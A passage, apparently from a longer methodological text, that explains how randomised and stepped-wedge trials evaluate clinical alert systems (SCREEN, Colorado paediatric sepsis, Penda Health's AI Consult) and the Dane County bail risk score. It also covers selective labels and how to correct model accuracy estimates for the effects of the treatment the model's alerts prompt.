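|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 3% (hidden) | 3% (visible) | 3.5% (visible) |
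| Ward B | 3% (hidden) | 4% (hidden) | 3.5% (visible) |

The alert's benefit appears only in period 2, when ward A has alerts and ward B does not. Average mortality is 3.3% whether alerts are hidden or visible, so comparing the averages makes the alert seem useless.

### SCREEN: 45 wards and a three-point score

SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, hid sepsis alerts from clinicians on some wards while showing them on others. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. They randomly divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. All wards began with hidden alerts, and one more group switched to visible alerts about every two months.

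The alert used a points score, not machine learning. A patient got one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered the alert. On wards with visible alerts, a pop-up instructed the nurse to notify the medical team and prompted the doctor to record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. Managers also received reports on how often staff responded.

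The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. The figures below come from the summary by Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials.

| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 29,442 | 30,613 |
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Triggered an alert | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| *Flagged patients only:* | | |
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 72.3% | 12.7% |
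| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Unadjusted mortality was almost the same in the two groups. After adjustment for time and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The adjustment was necessary because COVID-19 arrived during the trial, and 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had it on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so its estimated size depends on how well the statistical model captured the pandemic's effect on each ward.

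The treatment records also make a 15% reduction in deaths hard to explain. If only flagged patients benefited, the alerts would have prevented about 3 deaths per 100 of them. Doctors ordered early fluids for an extra 7.6 per 100 flagged patients, so more than one in three of those orders would have had to save a life. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports no significant increase in antibiotic orders within 12 hours of the alert, and a fall in deaths among patients with and without a documented infection. It suggests that better communication between nurses and doctors may have helped. If so, a different rule for choosing patients might have worked as well.

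When clinicians could see the alerts, patients had 20% higher adjusted odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment and 30% higher adjusted odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

### Four paediatric emergency departments in Colorado

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of machine learning models that used a child's electronic record, on arrival and again after two hours, to predict septic shock before it began. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. According to trials.co, which lists clinical trials, none of the four departments used the alerts in the first of five periods, and one more department switched them on at the start of each later period.

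Of 200,354 visits over about a year, 1,331 met the criteria for the analysis. The main measure was whether a child received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of staff suspecting sepsis, which happened in 39.0% of cases with the alerts and 38.9% without them. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.88). Starting from 38.9%, that interval corresponds to rates between 28% and 54% with the alerts, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. The alerts did not significantly change how many children went into shock or how soon they received antibiotics.

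The choice of measure limited what the trial could find. According to its registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Implementation Trial of Predictive Modeling to Enhance Diagnosis and Improve Treatment*, researchers identified patients when staff suspected sepsis and began an evaluation. If an alert leads a doctor to suspect sepsis at 10:00 instead of 11:00, and antibiotics and fluids follow 50 minutes later in either case, the child gets treatment an hour sooner but the main measure does not change. A child whose sepsis nobody suspected would not enter the analysis.

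The alerts may also have affected which patients entered the analysis. Each arm covered ten department-periods, yet the analysis includes 979 visits with the alerts and 352 without them. A large department that switched early could explain this, but so could alerts that made staff suspect sepsis more often. In the second case, the two groups would contain different kinds of patients even though the order in which departments switched was randomised.

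### Which link failed

A trial of this kind measures the combined effect of the model, the clinicians' response to it and the treatment they give. In planning SCREEN, Arabi and colleagues expected 18.3% of patients to trigger an alert and 8.16% of those patients to die, with 90% of these deaths in the group with sepsis. They assumed that early treatment would halve the deaths from sepsis, so the expected reduction in mortality was 0.183 × 0.0816 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.67 percentage points. If any of these factors is close to zero, the trial will show no effect, and the outcome alone will not show which factor was responsible.

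Records of what staff did can narrow this down, especially if the software logs its hidden alerts. In the invented examples below, 10% of all patients deteriorate, and in each case the trial finds no benefit.

| Why the alert made no difference | Flagged patients who deteriorate, alerts hidden | Flagged patients treated, alerts hidden | Flagged patients treated, alerts visible |
|---|---|---|---|
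| The model flags the wrong patients | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Staff already know whom to treat | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Staff ignore the alerts | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| The treatment does not work | 40% | 10% | 75% |

Evaluators can distinguish the second row from the others only by comparing the two arms. In the third row, a log of opened alerts helps them tell whether staff saw the alert and disagreed or never saw it.

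The Colorado investigators favour the second explanation. In an interview for CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), they said their hospitals had been working to improve sepsis care for ten years, and suggested that alerts might do more elsewhere. Still, only 39% of the children received both treatments within the hour, so care had room to improve unless many of them didn't need the fluid. Alerts were also infrequent, which limited how much they could change. Clinicians liked the alert as a safety net, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial.

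### Checking notes in Nairobi without showing the result

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, kept records that make it possible to distinguish between these explanations. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As a clinician types, Penda's assistant, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o, a large language model (software trained on a vast amount of text to write and answer questions), to check the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. The assistant displays green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

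*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the assistant. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and logging the colour without displaying anything. Independent doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

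The shadow records showed that the assistant had little effect at first. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check of the notes still found a serious problem. At the start it was 35% to 40% in both groups. The managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and concluded that clinicians weren't acting on them. They made the software faster, coached staff and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in errors also grew.

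| Errors, relative to clinicians without the assistant | First month | Main study period |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% fewer (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% fewer (6.8 to 18.3) |

If the study had ended after a month, it would have found no clear effect on either kind of error, and the likely reason, based on the shadow records, would have been the clinicians' response.

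However, these errors were judged from written notes. If the assistant prompts a clinician to record advice they would have given anyway, the visit gets a better rating although the patient received the same care. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% instead of 12.7%. The larger reduction could have arisen because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy OpenAI's models. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the assistant group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

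A later trial of the same assistant mainly measured patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

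After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). As in SCREEN, the adjusted result was more favourable than the raw one. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the assistant group and 401 to the other. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit.

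A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4%, so following it partly was often not enough. Even so, the assistant group wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. It remains uncertain whether fuller use would have prevented more failures, or whether most failures in primary care have causes that better decisions during the visit can't remove.

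### Clinicians who learn from the alerts

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the assistant. Korom and colleagues' data support this choice. Among clinicians with the assistant, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so they had begun to avoid the problems before any alert appeared. If those clinicians had also seen control patients, those patients would have benefited too.

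Habits can also pass between colleagues. Suppose an assistant lowers errors from 40% to 30%, and half of this improvement spreads to clinicians without the assistant. The trial then compares 30% with 35% and finds half the true effect. Shadow mode can reveal this, because the control group's hidden checks would turn red less often over time. At Penda, the share that turned red stayed at 45% to 50%, which suggests that little had spread.

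The later trial may have had more of this problem. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study's rollout ended in the same network, so some of its control clinicians had probably spent weeks working with the assistant. Any habits they kept would have made the two groups more alike. In SCREEN, staff sometimes saw alerts that were meant to be hidden, partly because patients moved between wards. Arabi and colleagues planned an extra analysis that excluded control patients from the 90 days before each ward switched.

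Learning also makes it harder to compare flagged patients. At Penda, clinicians with the assistant triggered fewer red alerts, so their visits that still turned red were probably harder cases than those in the control group. Korom and colleagues found 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors among visits with a red alert for diagnosis and 16.0% fewer among all visits, but only the second figure compares the groups as randomised. Comparisons of flagged patients in SCREEN need the same caution, because fewer patients were flagged where alerts were visible. Nurses who know that a borderline reading will trigger a pop-up may record it differently, although the pandemic could also explain the gap.

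### Withholding the advice

In a trial with hidden alerts, the software may record that a patient is in danger while nobody at the bedside knows. The main justification is that nobody yet knows whether showing the alert does more good than harm. When SCREEN began, two earlier randomised trials of alerts for deteriorating ward patients had found no significant difference in outcomes, and SCREEN found signs of harm as well as benefit. A stepped-wedge design also gives every ward the alert eventually. But the main justification weakens if evidence of benefit builds up while some wards are still waiting.

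Consent requirements for such studies have varied. For the first Penda study, the ethics committee accepted patients' general consent to research, because the phased rollout did not change the care they would otherwise have received. In the later trial, patients and clinicians gave written consent, and an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Korom and colleagues also planned to check reports of harm in the control group to see whether a hidden alert could have prevented it. A trial could instead show the most serious alerts in both groups, but it could not then measure the effect of showing those alerts, which may matter most.

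Random assignment need not reduce the total amount of help. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, by Winston Chen, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens, gives the example of a hospital with a team that phones patients after discharge. To evaluate a model, the hospital could pause the calls, but that would leave the team idle. If it instead randomises which eligible patients get a call, the team can make as many calls as before.

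### Scoring the model with the same trial

A trial of whether alerts help patients can also measure the model's accuracy. Control patients are chosen at random, so they represent everyone in the trial, and the alert does not affect their outcomes. Accuracy computed from them alone is therefore unbiased. As with a silent period, this is accuracy under usual care, which may differ from the model's accuracy at predicting what would happen without treatment.

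Adding the patients whose alerts were visible brings the bias back. Suppose the hospital from the first example runs its silent and live periods at the same time, as a trial with 1,000 patients in each group. The AUROC is 0.83 with hidden alerts and 0.78 with visible ones. The average, 0.80, is wrong as an estimate of the model's accuracy without the alert. Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error:

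average AUROC − true AUROC = π × [C − τ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁)(true AUROC − 0.5)] / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

Here π is the share of patients in the treated group, μ₀ and μ₁ are the event rates without and with treatment, and τ is μ₁ − μ₀. C is the covariance between a patient's rank in the model's scores, from 0 to 1, and the change that treatment makes to that patient's risk. C is negative when treatment lowers risk most in patients with high scores. In the example, "treatment" means showing the alert, π is 0.5, the event rates are 10% and 7%, and C is −0.012. The error is then −0.028, the gap between 0.83 and 0.80 before rounding.

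The formula matters most when a hospital is choosing between two models. Averaging can rank the worse one higher if the better model gives higher scores to the patients whom the treatment helps most, because the prevented events count against the better model. If a model's scores are unrelated to how much patients benefit, C is zero and the average can be too high.

Using only control patients avoids this error but discards more than half the data in some trials. Chen and colleagues' method, nuisance parameter weighting, keeps the treated patients and reweights them to resemble untreated ones. It does this in two ways, with an AUROC for each:

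estimate = (1 − π) × AUROC(control) + π × [AUROC(ω) + AUROC(τ)] / 2.

For AUROC(ω), researchers use the control patients to estimate each person's untreated risk, ω(x), from the recorded data x. Each treated patient then counts as an event with weight ω(x) and as a non-event with weight 1 − ω(x). In the example, the 200 flagged patients with visible alerts each have an untreated risk of 40%, so they count as 80 events and 120 non-events. The 800 unflagged patients, at 2.5%, count as 20 events and 780 non-events. The AUROC is again 0.83. This calculation does not use the treated patients' actual outcomes.

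AUROC(τ) uses their recorded outcomes and adds back the events that treatment prevented. For patients with the same recorded data, the number of events without treatment is

recorded events − number of patients × τ(x),

where τ(x) is the estimated change in risk for such patients. Visible alerts lowered the flagged patients' average risk from 40% to 25%, so the calculation is 50 − 200 × (−0.15) = 80 events. The unflagged patients keep their 20. Averaging the two AUROCs reduces the effect of random error in either estimate.

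Chen and colleagues tested the method on records of 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratories had tested each patient's bacteria against two antibiotics, so the outcome was known under both. This let the researchers imitate a trial by hiding one of the two results at random. The method ranked 31 prediction models more accurately than an analysis of control patients alone in samples of up to 1,000 patients, but simple averaging made the ranking worse.

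They also applied it to a real trial at the University of Michigan's hospital, which randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to get a phone call or not. Of the 876 patients in the call group, 17.4% returned to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, compared with 19.3% of the 642 controls. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model predicted these returns better than LACE, a simpler index it already used. For an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage, a study would need more than 1,000 participants if it used only control patients, about 500 with simple averaging, and about 200 with the new method.

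The fivefold saving is uncertain. The 80% is how often a method declares Epic's model better, so a method biased towards that model would also score well, as simple averaging did. The new method is unbiased only if its estimates of ω(x) and τ(x) are unbiased, which is hard to achieve with 200 patients. The estimates could also favour Epic's model if they and the model rely on similar information in the electronic record. Comparing two equally accurate models would help to check for bias, since a sound method should declare a difference only about 5% of the time.

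Penda's shadow records could support a similar test of the assistant. Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54.0% of those that ended in yellow and 33.6% of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% in all three colours. But these figures combine both groups. A visit in the alert group stayed red only if the clinician ignored or rejected the advice, whereas clinicians in the control group never saw the alerts. Error rates from the control group alone would show more clearly how well the assistant recognises poor care. A hospital that wanted to keep checking this after a trial would need to keep a small group without alerts.

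## A bail court in Wisconsin: measuring the judge, the algorithm and the two together

At Penda Health, researchers had independent doctors judge whether clinicians had made the right decisions. For a bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin, another team worked out how to measure a change in decision quality from recorded outcomes alone, and also estimated how well the algorithm would have done without a judge.

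A person arrested in Dane County soon appears before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who sets the terms of release until the case is settled. The commissioner can require a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score meant to help with this decision. According to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran the trial, scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built the PSA from past data on criminal history, demographics, new crimes and missed court dates.

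The PSA rates a person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each on a scale of 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. It does not use race or gender. The scoring rules are in the slides for a talk, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025). A pending charge adds three points to the new-crime total and being 22 or younger adds two, so a 21-year-old with a pending charge and no record gets five points, which convert to a score of 4. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

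Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers could see them in advance, so prosecutors could not influence which group a case entered. The published analyses cover only the first hearing for each of 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months. The table combines counts from Imai and colleagues and from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed the cases in a paper with the same title as the talk.

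| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Received a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Received cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Received cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score moved decisions towards its recommendations, some towards signature bonds and others away from them, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed. Outcomes hardly changed either, but outcomes alone don't show whether decisions improved, because a court could reduce crime by jailing more people, including many who would not have committed any.

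### Outcomes that the decision hides

Court records show the mistake when a judge releases someone who then offends, but not when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes ("labels") they can observe. In the same way, they cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

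A model can also leave outcomes unobserved by reducing testing. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) study this in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. Their models predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, so that an alert can advise doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the results the model was surest about go missing. Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of 600 predictable tests and 60% of 400 uncertain ones, or 81% overall. Once doctors stop ordering the 600, its observed accuracy falls to 60%.

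Corbin and colleagues simulated such alerts for three common tests at Stanford, and the AUROC calculated from the remaining results was up to 20% too low. They propose withholding a random 5% of the alerts and counting each of those tests 20 times, which recovered the true AUROC in the simulations. The method does not require knowing why doctors accept or reject advice, but the estimate becomes less precise as the hospital withholds fewer alerts.

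### Four kinds of decision

In the court trial, randomisation provides enough of the missing information to compare judges with and without the score. The case number determined whether the judge saw the score, so apart from chance, both groups of cases have the same share of people who would offend if released.

Suppose that, without the score, judges release 700 people in every 1,000 cases, and 140 of them offend. With the score, they release 720, and 130 offend. Let q be the unknown number in every 1,000 who would offend if released. Everyone in that group is either released or detained, so the number of them detained is q − 140 without the score and q − 130 with it.

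| Decision | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, offends (wrong release) | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released, does not offend (correct release) | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Detained, would have offended (correct detention) | q − 140 | q − 130 | +10 |
| Detained, would not have offended (needless detention) | 440 − q | 410 − q | −30 |

The unknown q cancels out of every difference. Per 1,000 cases, the score leads to 10 more correct detentions and 30 fewer needless ones, so judges make 40 fewer wrong decisions.

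The exact number of wrong decisions in each group is unknown. We know from the released people that q is at least 140, and it is at most 410 because 590 people in the second group did not offend. Judges therefore made between 170 and 440 wrong decisions without the score and between 130 and 400 with it. For every possible q, they made 40 fewer with the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this in general. In symbols, with FP for the share of needless detentions and TN for the share of correct releases,

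FP(shown) − FP(hidden) = TN(hidden) − TN(shown).

One line of this argument has the wrong sign in the journal version, but the main formula there is correct. To weigh the two kinds of mistake, a court can choose a number c for how bad a needless detention is relative to a wrong release. The score then changes the weighted total of mistakes by the change in wrong releases plus c times the change in needless detentions, which is −10 − 30c in the example.

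The four-cell calculation, unlike inverse probability weighting, does not need overlap or a record of the judges' reasons, because it relies on whether the judge saw the score, not on whether the defendant was detained.

### Judges with and without the score

In the Dane County data, a signature bond counts as release and cash bail counts as detention. This is approximate, since some people pay their bail and go home, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked to hold them. Applying the calculation to the counts from Imai and colleagues gives the following changes per 1,000 cases when commissioners saw the score.

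| Outcome | Wrong signature bonds | Needless cash bail | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | −10.7 | −6.7 | −17.4 |
| Missed court date | +1.9 | +5.9 | +7.8 |
| New violent crime | +8.2 | +12.2 | +20.4 |

All these differences could be due to chance. For new crimes, the raw counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 90 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 to about 55 more. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, age and other recorded traits in a slightly updated dataset and found no significant change for any of the three outcomes. They call the estimates relatively precise, but an interval as wide as the raw one would include both improvements a court would want and harms it would not accept.

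### The score alone

The PSA did not make the decisions in any group, but researchers know what it recommended in every case. When it agreed with the judge, the two would have made the same mistakes, so these cases do not affect the comparison. When the judge released someone the PSA would have detained, researchers can tell from the records who was right. They cannot tell when the judge detained someone the PSA would have released, because nobody saw how that person would have behaved if released.

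In the example, suppose the algorithm would have detained 200 of the 700 people released without the score, and 60 of those 200 offended. It would have avoided 60 wrong releases but added 140 needless detentions, a net 80 more mistakes than the judge. Suppose it would also have released 90 of the 300 people the judge detained. This adds 90 mistakes if all 90 would have offended and avoids 90 if none would have, so the algorithm makes between 10 fewer and 170 more mistakes than the judge overall. Like the widest ranges for the liver and alert models, these limits require no assumption about the reasons for past decisions.

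The cases in which judges saw the score can narrow the range. The algorithm recommends release for 590 people per 1,000 in both groups. Judges without the score released 500 of these 590, and 80 of the 500 offended. Suppose judges with the score released 540 of their 590, and 465 did not offend. Then at most 125 of the 590 would have offended if all had been released. Because the groups are alike, the same limit applies to the group without the score. In that group, 80 people offended after release, so at most 45 of the 90 who were not released would have offended. The algorithm therefore makes at most 80 more mistakes than the judges, rather than 170.

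In Dane County, commissioners imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 9.4% of cases without the score and 7.4% with it, a small difference. Following the PSA alone would have led to cash bail in about 36% of all cases, compared with 25% under the commissioners. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the PSA alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than commissioners' decisions without the score, but not significantly fewer wrong releases. When the outcome was a new crime, the PSA's overall error rate was clearly worse than the commissioners' only for some groups, including non-white arrestees.

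Whether the commissioners were better therefore depends on c, how bad needless cash bail is relative to a wrong signature bond. For new crimes, the commissioners alone were clearly better than the PSA alone if c is at least 1.78. The preprint gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these thresholds the results are inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any value of c from 0.01 to 100.

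The same records can be used to test an algorithm that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama 3 the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did. But Llama 3 had only 12 facts about each person, while commissioners also read a police affidavit and heard from lawyers, and far stronger models now exist. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the full case file.

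Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the PSA would help. Under the best rule they found, commissioners see it only when the person has a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. Compared with never showing the PSA, this would reduce wrong decisions about new crimes by only about 1 per 100 cases.

### The score must act only through the decision

The calculation assumes that showing the commissioner the score affects a defendant's behaviour only by changing the bail decision. But a defendant who learns of the score might behave differently because of it. Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing during the trial at which the commissioner, with the defendant in the room, called the case close and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Such remarks probably have little effect on later behaviour. It is more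 worrying that the score could affect behaviour through supervision, which the PSA's recommendation also covers, or through the lawyers on both sides, who saw the score when the commissioner did.

Suppose the score changes no bail decisions but leads commissioners to order closer supervision, which prevents 20 offences per 1,000 cases among people with signature bonds. The calculation would show 20 more correct uses of cash bail and 20 fewer needless ones, although the same people received cash bail in both groups. It would wrongly attribute the benefit of supervision to better decisions about cash bail.

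### Sorting people by how they would respond

The four-cell calculation counts detention as correct if the person would offend if released, even if detention would not stop them. Imai and colleagues avoid this by considering both potential outcomes. They call people "safe" if they would not offend under either decision, "preventable" if they would offend only if released, and "risky" if they would offend under both. A useful score should make judges stricter with preventable cases and more lenient with safe ones.

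No one can tell which type an individual belongs to, so this method needs more assumptions, including that detention never makes a person more likely to offend. With that assumption, researchers can determine the direction of the score's effect on each type, though chance can still obscure it. For example, if showing the score reduces new crimes, it must have made judges stricter with preventable cases. To estimate the size of the effect, researchers also need data on everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour. It is doubtful that they have it here, because lawyers sometimes told commissioners about a person's job, family or time in the community, and the dataset lacks this information.

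With these assumptions, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of people were safe with respect to missing court, 13% preventable and 20% risky. Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on how commissioners treated any of these groups. There were signs that it made them more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men at risk of committing violent crime. This would have widened the existing gap in how men and women were treated, while racial differences among men hardly changed. The estimates come from preliminary data, and few of the arrestees were women.

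Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when commissioners saw the score, compared with 58% when they did not. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another.

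Cases can also be divided by how the commissioner would respond to the advice. Commissioners agreed with the PSA in 5.6 percentage points more cases when they saw it. If seeing the score never made a commissioner reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed, it changed the decision in about 56 of every 1,000 cases. If the bail decision affected the outcome for 5% of those people, the score changed the outcome in about 3 of every 1,000 cases, and not always for the better. No trial of this size could detect so small a change, even if the score ranked people's risks very well.

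Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA also classified risk poorly in Dane County, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. But these rates cover only people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail throughout, the high scorers who got out were safer than their scores implied, and the rates understate how well the score classifies risk. Using the group whose commissioners did not see the score does not remove this problem, because those commissioners also chose whom to detain.

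### From the courtroom to the ward

A hospital that randomly hides alerts could use the four-cell calculation to find out whether doctors treat the right patients more often when they see the alerts. It would count how many treatments went to patients who would have deteriorated without treatment, and how many went to patients who would have stayed well. This would have helped to tell apart the hospitals with identical records in the TREWS section, because it shows whether the alert changed which patients doctors treated as well as how many.

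The assumption that advice acts only through one recorded decision is harder to meet on a ward. An alert can lead a nurse to check on a patient more often, speed up a scan or prompt a call to a specialist, even if the patient never receives the treatment that researchers chose to count. At Kaiser Permanente, deaths fell although the researchers found no consistent change in recorded care. Researchers using the four-cell calculation would attribute such a fall to better selection of patients for treatment, much as they would misinterpret the effect of supervision in the court.

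Treatment is also rarely all-or-nothing. Imai and colleagues handle graded decisions by splitting cash bail at $1,000 and asking what is the least bail that would prevent an offence. Doctors could define the smallest effective dose of a drug in the same way, but only if a larger dose never does more harm. That assumption is uncertain even for bail, because people who struggle to pay may turn to crime, and it is false for fluids in sepsis, because too much can damage the lungs.

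The hospital equivalent of a risky case is a patient who will die with or without treatment. The four-cell calculation counts treating that patient as a correct decision. If an alert prompts doctors to treat 30 more such patients, the number of correct decisions rises by 30 but no one benefits. A hospital would therefore need to report patient outcomes as well as the number of correct treatments, as the Dane County researchers did for defendants.

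In Dane County, the same commissioners decided cases with and without the score, so they could have learned its patterns and applied them to both, blurring the comparison. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case's assignment affected later decisions, and their evidence supported the assumption that it did not. This carry-over is more likely on a ward, where staff share patients and talk to each other. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials where it can occur.

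Written cases avoid selective labels because researchers set the right answer in advance. This let Sivaraman and colleagues score both their physicians and the advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians' plans followed guidelines in 50.5% of 200 scenarios before the physicians saw an AI recommendation and in 70.0% afterwards. The recommendation improved 25.5% of the plans and worsened 3.0%. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look at the case, and a plan that follows a guideline on paper might not have led to a better outcome for a patient.

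Measuring how advice affects real outcomes requires a comparison group of cases decided without it, and hospitals and courts tend to stop keeping such a group once a trial is over. MDRC (2023), a research organisation that works with the county, reports that Dane County made the PSA available in all assessed cases from January 2020. This was four years before the final results, and it left no later cases without the score for comparison.

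## Monitoring a live model: correcting its accuracy for the treatment it prompts

A hospital that shows its alerts to every clinician is in the same position as Dane County after its trial. The hospital needs to notice if the model gets worse, for example because the patients change or the laboratory adopts a new test. But recorded accuracy also falls when the alerts work, because treatment prevents some of the events the model predicted. Ansari and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, propose a way to correct the records for these prevented events without hiding alerts from anyone.

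### Separating the effect on treatment from the effect on outcomes

The method asks how much the alerts change who gets treated and, separately, how much treatment changes a patient's risk. If the model affects patients only through treatment, it makes no difference to those who would have received the treatment anyway, or to those who would have gone without it either way. Its whole effect comes from patients who get the treatment because of the model and patients who miss out on it because of the model. Nobody can tell which patients these are, but Ansari and colleagues show that the hospital does not need to know. The model's effect on the event rate, E, is

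E = (average effect of treatment on patients treated after launch × share of patients treated after launch) − (the same product before launch).

In the original example, nobody received the treatment before the launch. Afterwards staff treated 15% of all patients and lowered their risk by 20 percentage points, so E is 0.15 × (−0.20), or −3 points. The hospital then needs four figures from its live records: the overall event rate r (7%), the share of patients flagged f (20%), the event rate among flagged patients p (25%) and the event rate among unflagged patients w (2.5%). The corrected measures are

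PPV = p − E / f

sensitivity = 1 − w(1 − f) / (r − E)

specificity = (1 − f)(1 − w) / (1 − r + E).

The PPV is 0.25 + 0.03/0.20 = 0.40, which matches the silent period. The sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80% and the specificity is 0.78/0.90 = 86.7%, which are also correct. Repeating the calculation at every possible threshold gives the AUROC.

The correction depends heavily on the estimated effect of treatment. The table shows the results if the hospital gets that effect wrong.

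| Assumed effect on treated patients | Effect of the model, E | PPV | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 25% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| −10 points | −1.5 points | 32.5% | 76.5% | 85.2% |
| −20 points (true) | −3 points | 40% | 80% | 86.7% |
| −30 points | −4.5 points | 47.5% | 82.6% | 88.1% |

Ansari and colleagues show that the error in the PPV equals the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert. (Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, which affects the direction of the error but not its size.) Here the model prompts 150 extra treatments for 200 alerts, so every 10 points of error in the treatment effect moves the PPV by 7.5 points. The error nearly disappears where the model cannot increase the number of treatments, provided that confounding distorts the estimated effect equally before and after the launch. If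 intensive care is always full, for example, alerts change which patients get a bed but not how many.

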